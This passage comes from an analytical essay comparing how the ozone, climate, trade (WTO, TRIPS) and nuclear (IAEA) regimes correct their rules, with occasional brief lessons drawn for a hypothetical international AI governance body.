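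The consumption requirement gave the largest users of CFCs much of the power. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), the text of the London Amendment, replaced it with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other members. This voting rule resembles the compromise that the United States and some EU countries later blocked for climate finance. The amendment also created a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance, which gave them less reason to oppose stricter limits.

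By June 2026, members had used the clause to adopt 14 sets of adjustments at seven meetings, held in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. Some changes were large, such as the 1990 decision to phase out the main CFCs completely instead of halving their use. Others were small, such as a 1995 adjustment that lowered a figure in the limit on HCFCs, a family of substitute chemicals, from 3.1% to 2.8%.

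The first adjustments took just over eight months to come into force, as the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) show. The climate treaties, apart from Paris, took much longer:

| Change | Adopted | In force | Time | Ratification needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 months | No |
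| Ozone adjustments | November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 months | No |
| Ozone adjustments | December 1995 | August 1996 | 8 months | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years, 2 months | Yes |
| Doha Amendment | December 2012 | December 2020 | 8 years | Yes |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months | Yes |
| Kigali Amendment (ozone) | October 2016 | January 2019 | Just over 2 years | Yes |

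### The HFC mistake

The last row concerns a mistake that the ozone treaty helped to cause. As manufacturers gave up CFCs, many turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) for refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs were a good solution to the ozone problem because they do not destroy ozone, but many of them warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

Climate negotiators knew this by 1997, when they included HFCs among the six types of gas that Kyoto covered. But Kyoto could not solve the problem because it limited only developed countries' total emissions. Those countries could keep using HFCs if they cut another gas instead, and developing countries had no limits at all. The ozone treaty had technical experts, a fund and almost universal membership, but HFCs were not on its list of chemicals. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment that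 countries must ratify, so the adjustment clause did not apply.

Micronesia and Mauritius, two island states, proposed such an amendment in 2009. India and some other developing countries objected that HFCs belonged in the climate talks and worried about the cost of alternatives. Members agreed on one in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after giving developing countries later deadlines. India and several Gulf states were among those given the latest deadlines.

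The formal correction therefore came 19 years after Kyoto and seven years after the first proposal. Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs did not peak until 2023, then fell in 2024, and that almost all members have met their first targets. Full implementation should avoid 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century, according to Xinhua. That estimate is relative to a world without the amendment and does not mean that temperatures will fall.

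Neither treaty would have handled HFCs well alone. The climate treaty gave countries a reason to count the warming HFCs caused, while the ozone treaty gave them better means of reducing HFC use. But having two treaties also gave opponents a respectable reason for delay, since members of each could say that the other was the proper place to act. A single agency for the whole atmosphere would have avoided that argument, but whether it would have acted sooner depends on its voting rule. If it had needed consensus, India could have blocked the change there too.

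### Who influenced the two regimes?

In the fight over the voting rule, lobbyists helped a few governments make the convention less able to pursue its stated aim of preventing dangerous climate change. This comes closer to capture than openly defending oil exports in a negotiation, which is not capture. The lobbyists only had to help prevent agreement on one procedural rule in 1995, and the effect has outlasted the early campaigns of both main lobby groups and several generations of delegates.

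Oil exporters have not won every dispute since then. Governments adopted both Kyoto and Paris despite the missing rule. But Depledge finds that a few objectors have often weakened, delayed or stopped decisions. This influence is hard to measure because negotiators may leave out proposals they expect Saudi Arabia or another country to reject.

Industry also influenced the ozone talks. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted regulation for years but came to support international limits in 1986, while it was working on substitutes. Later, some chemical companies that had developed replacements for HFCs supported the Kigali Amendment. Their interests helped the treaty both times, but the companies also benefited from selling HFCs in between. A regulator that depends on industry for alternatives may replace one harmful product with another that the same companies want to sell.

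The ozone treaty also allows exemptions for uses with no practical substitute. American strawberry growers continued to use methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, for about a decade after the general deadline of 2005. Members had to approve the exemptions, so other countries could see them and had regular chances to refuse. Oil exporters have a stronger position in the climate talks because they can keep the status quo just by withholding agreement.

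### How much does the amendment rule explain?

The number of institutions explains little of the difference in speed between the climate and ozone regimes. The climate convention was already deadlocked over voting in 1995, when governments still hoped to build a single comprehensive regime. The ozone treaty was just as centralized, but its parties corrected it much faster.

Comparing changes within the ozone treaty is more informative because the membership and many other conditions were similar. Adjustments took effect in eight to ten months in the cases above, while the Kigali Amendment took more than two years after adoption because countries had to ratify it. The comparison is imperfect because adding a whole family of gases is a bigger step than tightening an existing limit. Still, the need for ratification slows correction. The climate treaties already allow amendments by a three-quarters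 majority, but those amendments do not bind countries that refuse to ratify them.

The ozone treaty also addressed an easier problem. A small number of companies made CFCs, substitutes became available, and rich countries could afford to help poorer ones pay for them. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy and much of some governments' income. In practice, members of the ozone treaty have agreed on adjustments by consensus, so the option to vote may have mattered mainly as a threat. Depledge describes a similar effect in the climate talks, where countries have usually backed down when a chair threatened a vote on procedure.

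A good amendment rule therefore helps most when a large majority is willing to act and only a few members resist. It cannot create that majority, and governments with a lot to lose may refuse to adopt the rule, as the oil exporters did. The best time to adopt one may be before members know which of them it will hurt.

An adjustment clause would have helped only partly with the hypothetical AI testing rule. If members had learned that smaller models were also dangerous, two-thirds of them could have lowered the computing threshold within a year. But testing models by what they can do, regardless of size, would have been a new kind of rule and, like the phase-down of HFCs, would probably have needed a full amendment, unless the drafters had let members adjust what the rule measures as well as the threshold.

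## Trade: a central court, and patent rules moved between forums

Unlike the climate treaties, the World Trade Organization was founded in 1995 with a court whose rulings the losing side could not block. The court heard appeals until December 2019, when it stopped because the United States would not agree to new judges.

The WTO also administers the main global rules on patents. Rich countries moved these rules there from a UN agency where they had trouble getting what they wanted. Poorer countries later used health, biodiversity and farming bodies to push back. Both sides gained from having a choice of forum, but not equally.

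### Two levels of judges

Before 1995, members had to adopt a trade ruling by consensus, so the loser could block it. The WTO's founders reversed the rule, and members now adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. This makes adoption practically automatic.

A WTO case begins with talks between the two governments. If the talks fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually three people who serve only for that case. The other government can refuse the first request but not the second. In November 2026, the United States refused Brazil's request for a panel on additional US duties of 25% and 12.5%, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

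Until 2019, either side could appeal a panel's report on points of law to the Appellate Body. It had seven members with four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. If the loser still did not comply, the winner could ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) explains that these remedies cover only future harm and become available only after any appeal ends. A government that breaks the rules therefore gains from delay.

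If the two sides in a dispute cannot agree on panellists, the WTO's director-general can choose them. But because the Appellate Body served all members, they all appointed its judges by consensus. The WTO's founders had ended the losing side's power to veto rulings, but the consensus rule still let any member block the appointment of a judge.

Small countries did use the court against large ones. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counts 327 disputes against the EU, the United States, China and Russia up to September 2025. The United States faced 165 of them, and members other than the EU and China brought more than two-thirds of those. But governments tend to file only if the affected industry is organised and they have enough lawyers and market power to make winning worthwhile. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American limits on online gambling in 2005, but its trade with the United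 States was too small for retaliation to hurt.

Even a larger opponent could wait a long time for the United States to act on a ruling. In 2000, a panel ruled against part of US copyright law in a case the EU had brought, and the United States did not appeal. American officials were still promising to consult Congress about it 26 years later, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

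### How one member stopped the appeals

American officials complained for years that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers. They said it missed its 90-day deadline, reviewed facts as well as law, and gave opinions on questions it did not need to decide. They objected mainly that its rulings created obligations members had never accepted. In late 2026 they said they had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. USTR argues that limits on judges protect American sovereignty, because without them the country could become subject to rules Congress has not approved.

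According to Comerma, some scholars emphasise judicial overreach as a cause of the crisis, while others point to wider failures in how the WTO is governed or the collapse of the political bargain behind it.

If the judges misread an agreement, WTO members can correct them by adopting an official interpretation with a three-quarters majority. Members have never done so, partly because they prefer to decide by consensus, and the government that won a case has little reason to join a consensus against the ruling. A member unhappy with the court's reading therefore had few options except to obstruct appointments. The American veto was a crude way of correcting the court because it stopped all rulings, good and bad.

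The Obama administration opposed the reappointment of one judge in 2016. The Trump administration began blocking all appointments in 2017, and the Biden administration kept blocking them. The terms of two of the last three judges ended in December 2019, leaving too few to hear a case. The last judge left in November 2020.

This was foreseeable, and in 2017 the lawyer Pieter Jan Kuijper proposed a way around it. The WTO's founding agreement allows a majority vote when consensus fails, and he argued that members could appoint judges this way, although the court's own procedures call for consensus. Members did not try his proposal. The United States might have left the WTO if outvoted, and other governments value their own vetoes. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), a history of the reform talks by Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe, reports that members still broadly agree on keeping consensus.

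On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that they start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again.

### Appeals to a court with no judges

Panels can still hear cases, and the loser can still appeal. Since nobody can hear the appeal, the case stops there, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void".

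Panels issued 25 reports from 2020 to 2022, and governments appealed 18 of them into the void. Pahis found that the government accused of breaking the rules filed 17 of the 18. An accused government that loses can block the ruling by appealing, while a complainant that loses gains nothing from an appeal that never ends. The United States filed eight of the appeals and India three. The total had reached 32 by April 2025, and governments have filed at least two more since.

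A recent American appeal shows how little a government now risks by losing a trade case. In 2024, China complained about US tax credits that paid a bonus to clean energy projects for using American steel and components. The United States defended the bonus only under an exception for protecting public morals, and did not deny that it broke the rules China cited (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). The panel rejected this defense in January 2026, and the United States appealed the next month. The same week, it blocked, for the 95th time, the proposal to fill the court (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

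Naidu concludes that the rules on such subsidies now bind only countries too weak to keep breaking them. Power helps, since few countries could pay for subsidies on this scale or ignore their trading partners' anger. But Morocco, Indonesia and Pakistan have also appealed into the void, so weaker members can use the loophole too.

WTO members brought about seven new cases a year in 2020–2022, compared with an average of 24 before that. They brought 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Panels still follow much of the Appellate Body's case law. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* describes how they treat its rulings as a starting point, although nobody can now reverse them for doing otherwise.

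### A substitute for willing members

In April 2020, less than five months after the court stopped, 19 WTO members (counting the EU as one) announced a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). WTO rules allow any two governments to settle a dispute by arbitration if both consent, and MPIA participants commit in advance to use arbitration for appeals between them. The advance commitment is important because a government that has just lost a case has little reason to consent.

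Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. The arrangement addresses several of the American complaints. Arbitrators should finish within 90 days, consider only questions of law, and address only the issues needed to settle the dispute. In the first case, over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, they issued their award on time, and some of their reasoning departed from the Appellate Body's. Other members, in replacing the Appellate Body, made changes that the United States had been unable to get from it.

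Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, including China, Japan, Brazil, Britain and the EU. If each EU country is counted separately, the arrangement covers 61 of the WTO's 166 members and 60% of world trade, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026). The United States, India and Indonesia have not joined.

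Pelc describes the arrangement as a workaround in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*. It repairs the court for its participants without American consent, but it cannot bind the United States, whose conduct caused the problem. Participants can still appeal into the void in disputes with outsiders, and the EU, China and Pakistan had each done so by the end of 2022. The EU later did it again in a dispute with Indonesia. EU officials point out in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026) that Indonesia had turned down repeated offers of arbitration and had itself appealed an earlier loss into the void.

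If an AI agency had a similar veto, its members might develop a similar workaround, with those willing still inspecting each other and recognising each other's tests. This would be useful, but it would not cover the most important models if the country that blocked the agency also had the most advanced laboratories.

### Changing the rules

The WTO has different procedures for different kinds of change:

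| Change | Who must agree | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing appeal judges | All members, by consensus | When members decide |
| Changing the court's procedures | All members, by consensus | When ministers approve it |
| Officially interpreting an agreement | Three-quarters of members | When members decide |
| Suspending a rule temporarily (a waiver) | Three-quarters of members, but in practice all | When members decide |
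| Amending most rules on goods or patents | Two-thirds of members if consensus fails, then ratification by two-thirds | For each country that ratifies |
| Amending the rule on equal treatment or the WTO's voting rules | Every member must ratify | When the last member ratifies |

Changes to the court are therefore among the hardest to agree on, because any member can block them. Once agreed, they are the easiest to put into effect, because international rules don't require parliaments to ratify them.

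The amendment on medicines shows how slow the usual procedure can be. WTO patent rules let a government license a factory to make a patented drug without the owner's consent, but mainly for its own market. Such licenses did not help countries without drug factories, because the rules limited how much other countries could make for them. Members agreed on a waiver in August 2003 and adopted a permanent amendment in December 2005. They set a ratification deadline of December 2007 and then repeatedly extended it. The amendment took effect in January 2017, more than 11 years after its adoption.

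This delay did less harm than the climate treaties' delays because the waiver applied in the meantime. But the procedure members agreed on was cumbersome, and the amendment made it permanent when it had been poorly tested. The only well-known imports under the procedure are two shipments of an AIDS drug from Canada to Rwanda, in 2008 and 2009.

Trade negotiations have also become slower as membership has grown. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26% in 1947. The round of talks that created the WTO lasted 91 months and produced a 38% cut among 125 parties. The later talks also covered much more than tariffs, so the larger number of countries only partly explains why they took longer.

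WTO members agreed in June 2022 to restore a fully working court by the end of 2024. A Guatemalan diplomat, Marco Molina, led informal talks until February 2024, when his government reportedly dismissed him. A new chair took over, but members missed the deadline. They came closest to agreement on improving poorer countries' access to the system. Ministers spent a day on WTO reform at a conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, with no meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog.

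Officials have since divided general reform into four subjects, including decision-making and fair competition, and are discussing the court separately. Third World Network reports that the chair restarted the court talks in mid-2026, and members have held sessions on alternatives such as making panel reports final. Making reports final would end appeals into the void, but it would also remove any chance of correcting a panel's mistake. The United States doubts that a reformed system is possible and told other members in April that they should consider whether it is before engaging further.

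In 1998, WTO members agreed temporarily not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, and they kept renewing the agreement for more than 25 years. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that it has lapsed and that a two-day meeting of the WTO's governing council failed to decide what to do about it. Renewal required consensus, so opponents could block it by withholding their consent, as Madison had feared.

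### Choosing between courts

Many countries also belong to regional trade agreements with their own courts or panels. Marc Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, asks how countries choose between these forums and the WTO. He argues that a complainant considers both where it is most likely to win and how it or others could use the ruling later.

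A WTO ruling can influence cases among all members, whereas a regional ruling matters mostly within the region. In 1996 the United States took its complaint about Canada's protection of local magazines to the WTO, where a victory could also help it against other countries that protected their culture. Mexico took a complaint about American duties on brooms to a panel under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Other trading partners were less likely to use a ruling there against Mexico's own policies. A country that expects to be accused of the same practice may prefer the smaller forum, or may not sue.

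Forum shopping can therefore affect which errors everyone learns about. If complainants take their most awkward cases to regional panels, a flaw in the global rules may stay hidden. Having a choice of forums can also help a country that faces an obstacle in one, provided the other doesn't have the same obstacle.

In 2000, Mexico asked for a NAFTA panel to decide how much sugar it could sell in the United States, but the United States did not appoint panellists. Mexico later taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than sugar, which hurt American corn syrup producers. The United States challenged the tax at the WTO. Mexico argued that the dispute was part of the larger one under NAFTA, but the WTO's judges would not decline the case, and the United States won.

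In December 2019, the same week the Appellate Body stopped working, the three countries fixed the fault in their regional system by signing changes to NAFTA's successor that made it much harder for one government to block a panel. The United States accepted these changes while blocking the global court, so it was not opposed to every binding trade panel.

### The WTO's influence on other treaties

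A strong central body can also affect negotiations elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues cite Robyn Eckersley (2004), who found that fear of conflict with WTO rules led environmental negotiators to avoid trade measures. This is often called the chilling effect. The ozone treaty, which predates the WTO, restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Later negotiators had to consider whether a similar measure would survive a challenge at the WTO.

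Negotiators could not always agree on which treaty should prevail when two conflicted. The preamble to the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on genetically modified organisms, provides both that the protocol does not change countries' rights under other agreements and that it is not subordinate to them. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving genetically modified crops, a WTO panel decided in 2006 that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because not all the parties to the dispute had joined it.

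The effect could reach AI policy through technical standards. WTO rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards when suitable ones exist. A country that wanted a stricter AI test than the international one might have to justify it in a trade case. It could try to show that the international standard was ineffective or inappropriate for the country's purpose, but a cautious government might just adopt the standard. A mistake by one technical committee could then spread to countries that had no part in writing the standard.

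### How patent rules moved into the trade talks

Companies that owned patents wanted this kind of enforcement for their own rights. Until the 1990s, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, oversaw the main international patent rules. Member countries could largely decide what could be patented and for how long, and dozens did not grant patents on medicines. In talks at WIPO in the early 1980s, developing countries sought weaker obligations, while the United States and its allies wanted stronger ones. The talks collapsed in 1984.

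Susan Sell (2003), in *Private Power, Public Law*, describes how a small group of American executives helped move patent and copyright rules into trade negotiations. In 1986 the heads of Pfizer and IBM helped found the Intellectual Property Committee, which represented 12 large companies, including drug, computer and entertainment firms. Pfizer's chief executive, Edmund Pratt, also chaired a committee that advised the US government on trade policy. The executives persuaded American officials to put patents and copyright on the agenda of the new trade round, then recruited business groups in Europe and Japan to persuade their governments. In 1988 the three groups published a joint proposal, and much of it reappeared in the final agreement.

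That agreement, known as TRIPS (Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights), took effect with the WTO in 1995. It requires members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years from the date of application in nearly every field of technology, including medicines. Governments can enforce it through the WTO's court, so a country that does not protect foreign patents can face tariffs on exports such as clothes or fruit.

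Brazil and India led the opposition but gave way. The United States had threatened or imposed trade penalties on countries with weak patent laws, and the new round offered developing countries better access to markets for textiles and farm goods. Countries also had to accept the whole package to join the WTO. As Richard Steinberg recounts in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), the United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement and joined the new one, so they no longer had to keep their markets open to countries that stayed in the old one.

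There is a fair case that this was capture. The trade system was meant to lower barriers to commerce, while a patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati, a strong supporter of free trade, objected that TRIPS mainly transfers money from poorer countries to richer ones. The executives also supplied much of the expertise that governments relied on.

But governments negotiated the agreement openly and had their own reasons to want it. American officials were worried about the country's trade deficit and saw patents as one of its strengths, and Sell recognises that this made them receptive. Developing countries also won transition periods of five to ten years, which the companies had opposed, and the poorest countries have repeatedly obtained longer ones. The companies greatly influenced the agreement by convincing powerful governments that they shared an interest,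 so rules against conflicts of interest inside the WTO would not have stopped them.

### Stricter bilateral deals

TRIPS set minimum standards, so countries could agree to stricter ones. From about 2000, the United States did this through trade deals with one or a few countries at a time, such as Jordan, Singapore, Chile and Morocco. These deals often extended patents to make up for delays in drug approval. They also barred generic drug makers for several years from relying on the original company's test results, even if the drug had no patent.

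A small country negotiating alone had little power to refuse if it wanted access to the American market. Each deal also helped companies from other countries, because TRIPS requires members to give the citizens of all WTO countries the same patent advantages they give to any one country's. Unlike the rules on tariffs, TRIPS has no general exception for regional trade deals. When Chile agreed to stricter protection for American companies, European and Japanese companies benefited too, without any government having to win a vote at the WTO.

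Some of these changes proved reversible. After Democrats won control of Congress in 2006, they made the Bush administration soften the medicine rules in agreements with Peru, Panama and Colombia. In 2017, the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a larger deal with 11 other countries. The others kept the agreement but suspended 22 provisions that they had accepted mainly to satisfy the United States. About half of these were on intellectual property.

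### Medicines and seeds

Developing countries and campaigners challenged TRIPS outside the WTO, in bodies dealing with health, biodiversity, farming and human rights, as Laurence Helfer describes in *Regime Shifting* (2004). Officials in these bodies knew about problems that trade negotiators had largely ignored, and the companies that had pushed for TRIPS had less influence there. The resulting resolutions and treaties gave governments alternative principles to bring back to the WTO.

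The clearest mistake in TRIPS concerned access to medicines. By 2000, AIDS was killing millions of people in Africa, where few patients could afford treatment costing more than $10,000 a year. Médecins Sans Frontières and other groups campaigned for cheaper drugs. Despite American resistance, the World Health Organization's members asked it to study how trade agreements affected health. In early 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination of AIDS drugs for $350 a year. The offer gave officials a working alternative and made it hard to argue that the high prices only reflected production costs.

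In April 2001, after public protests, drug companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa over a law that made it easier to import cheaper medicines. That October, after anthrax letters killed people in the United States, American and Canadian officials considered overriding the patent on a drug used to treat anthrax. Their governments then had more trouble objecting when poorer countries wanted the same power.

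WTO ministers adopted the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health in November 2001. Under it, governments may decide for themselves when to license a drug without the patent owner's consent and what counts as a national emergency. They arguably already had these rights from 1995, but the threat of a trade case made them afraid to use them. The declaration also called for a solution for countries without drug factories, which led to the waiver and the amendment.

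The dispute over seeds lasted longer and had a less clear result. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had treated plant genes as a common heritage since 1983, so that breeders everywhere could use them. The biodiversity convention of 1992 instead recognised each country's rights over the plants on its territory. Two years later, TRIPS required countries to protect new plant varieties through patents or another effective system. Developing countries wanted a share of the money foreign companies made from their plants, and seed companies wanted to own the varieties they bred.

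Raustiala and Victor found that governments sometimes created conflicts between rules in different forums on purpose, which they call "strategic inconsistency". A country that cannot change a rule in one forum may support an incompatible rule in another, so that negotiators eventually have to deal with the conflict. A 2001 FAO treaty set up a shared pool of 64 food and animal feed crops. Breeders cannot claim rights that limit access to seeds from the pool "in the form received". Negotiators left it unclear how much a company must change a seed before it can claim such rights.

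Countries with many native plants also wanted patent applicants to disclose where they had obtained genetic material. Colombia raised the idea at WIPO in 1999, and WIPO's members adopted a treaty on it in 2024. Developing countries thus got one of the rules they wanted through the agency that rich countries had left for the trade talks.

### Do many forums favour the powerful?

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, argue that fragmentation generally helps powerful states, partly because separate forums make it harder for weak states to form coalitions. In a forum that covers many subjects, a country worried about medicines can support another's position on cotton in return for help with patents. Weak states also have to find the staff to follow every negotiation, while a powerful state can attend them all and move to a new forum if the old one becomes too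 responsive to the weak.

They also argue that fragmentation hides intent. If a hundred separate agreements happen to favour one country, the result can look accidental, and its opponents have no single decision to attack. This is plausible but difficult to test, because a lack of visible planning would fit both a well-hidden strategy and a real accident.

Much of what happened in trade fits Benvenisti and Downs's argument. The United States left WIPO's talks when it could not win there, then used bilateral deals when WTO members resisted stricter rules. Benvenisti and Downs also expected powerful states to avoid or limit independent international judges, and 12 years later the United States stopped the WTO's appeals.

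TRIPS fits less well. Rich countries got it through a large package deal in a relatively central forum, where they could trade access to their markets for stronger patents. Linking issues helped them because they had more to offer. Six years later, linking issues helped poorer countries too. The United States and the EU wanted to start a new trade round at Doha, but any member could withhold consensus, so African countries and their allies made medicines a condition of their support. Health bodies had given them evidence and won them public sympathy, but the main concession came from the WTO.

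Weaker states benefited from the flexibilities in TRIPS. In a study of medicine procurement in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues (2018) found 176 possible uses of these flexibilities by 89 countries between 2001 and 2016. Governments carried out most of them. One hundred involved licensing drugs without the patent owner's consent or government use of patents, and 40 involved the poorest countries' exemption from drug patents. Governments also threatened to issue licences to get lower prices. Very little of this depended on the formal amendment, since most countries needed only the clearer interpretation agreed at Doha.

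The gains were still smaller than what rich countries had won by changing forums. TRIPS changed patent law in most of the world, and the basic 20-year term remains. Poorer countries got exceptions to its rules, but their governments had to choose to use them, sometimes under pressure not to. When Thailand licensed several drugs in 2006 and 2007, the United States moved it to a list of countries with serious patent problems. Helfer also warns that powerful countries may tolerate criticism in a weaker forum because it lets opponents vent their frustration without changing the rules that matter.

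The health campaign had advantages that many other coalitions would lack: a visible emergency, experienced campaigners and a manufacturer that could supply a cheap alternative. There was no comparable emergency over seeds, and the countries involved disagreed about whether to share plant genes or own them. A coalition of small states trying to change an AI standard would probably have to agree on a remedy before looking for a forum. It would also need a supplier for that remedy, and the companies with the most advanced models might be the only candidates.

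## Nuclear energy: the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and Chesterman lists it among the popular models for a global AI body. Its 35-seat Board of Governors can settle most questions by simple majority. No single member can veto an IAEA decision, whereas one member was able to stop the WTO's appeals.

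The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is much weaker than the agency the United States proposed in 1946, and it relies on other bodies to fill its gaps. After a serious failure of its inspections, its members took six years to agree on a remedy. A change to the size of its Board has been pending since 1999.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The diplomat Dean Acheson chaired a government committee on how to prevent an arms race. Its advisers, led by the public official David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

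The advisers doubted that inspectors could police a simple ban on bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons, so an inspector would have to guess what the owners intended. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to individual countries. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if a government seized those on its territory, other countries would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

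Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, added that punishment for violators should be certain and that no country could veto it. Acheson thought this would make Soviet agreement almost impossible.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of the plan's steps as well as to losing its veto. It would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb programme, while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was working. The Soviets wanted every country to destroy its bombs first and settle the controls later. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviets, who tested their own bomb in 1949. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the IAEA's Board, describes six years of nearly fruitless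 debate before the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

Baruch's plan to remove the veto over penalties needed the consent of a state that would lose its veto, much as the climate talks needed oil exporters to agree to majority voting. The authority's mistakes might also have been hard to correct. It alone would have controlled the plants and had experience of running them, so no country could have tried a different approach for comparison.

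### What governments built in 1957

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in 1953, and its Statute took effect in July 1957. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, and it checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It does not own mines or run enrichment plants for its members.

Under the agency's checks, called safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material and inspectors compare its records with what they count and measure. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Since 1970 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) accept inspections only where they choose. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections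 at over 1,300 facilities, according to an IAEA release (2025).

The Statute, as reprinted in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), gives each Board member one vote and requires a two-thirds majority for the budget. If a government breaks its agreement, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot impose general sanctions or authorise force. The Security Council can do both, but there the five nuclear powers have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

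The agency's two tasks can conflict, because an organisation that promotes nuclear energy has a reason to play down its dangers. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, and Congress split it up in 1974. The IAEA has kept both tasks, partly because many poorer countries joined for technical help and would have less reason to accept inspectors without it.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

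Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found that it was all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the site they were inspecting. Inspectors uncovered the programme, with help from satellite images and a defector, only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council ordered it to open its facilities.

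The inspectors had counted correctly, but the system mainly checked what governments declared and did little to find what they left out. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that its existing rules let it demand special inspections of undeclared sites. It demanded one in North Korea in 1993, after tests on plutonium there contradicted the country's account of how much it had made. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, but soon suspended its withdrawal.

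The agency's staff began a review that year and tested new methods in countries that volunteered. In 1995 the Board accepted the methods that needed no new legal authority, such as wiping surfaces inside nuclear plants to look for traces of undeclared work. The rest went into the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Board approved in May 1997.

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access to information and sites, so that they can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Additional Protocol*, 2021). For example, governments have to report on uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment, and inspectors can usually demand access to a site with 24 hours' notice.

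Each country has to accept the Additional Protocol separately. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that Australia had one in force by December 1997. The Board approved Algeria's in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024. By then, 137 of the 188 countries without nuclear weapons had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither.

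Countries with something to hide have the most reason to refuse the protocol, but some refuse on principle. Brazil opposes making it the standard for every country, according to the disarmament site Hiroshima for Peace.

The agency made a smaller correction in the same way. It had long excused countries with very little nuclear material from most inspections. In 2005 the Board decided this was a weakness and rewrote the standard text, but countries with the old text had to agree to the change. Fifteen had not agreed by the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency now declines to draw conclusions about whether those countries are complying, so they at least lose its endorsement.

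### The Board that members cannot enlarge

The outgoing Board picks 13 of the next Board's members, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference, where every country has a vote, elects the other 22. Changing these numbers takes a two-thirds vote at the Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, after which the change binds everyone. This procedure used to work reasonably fast:

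| Amendment | Approved | In force |
|---|---|---|
| From 23 seats to 25 | 1961 | 1963 |
| From 25 seats to 34 | 1970 | 1973 |
| From 34 seats to 35, to make room for China | 1984 | 1989 or 1990 |
| From 35 seats to 43 | 1999 | Not yet |

The IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* gives the third date as 1989, while Mayhew gives 1990.

By June 2025, 68 countries had accepted the 1999 amendment to Article VI of the IAEA's statute, and it needed 120 to take effect, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The number required rises as new countries join the agency. As a result, the amendment has moved further from taking effect: it was 49 acceptances short of the required 96 in 2007 and 52 short in June 2025.

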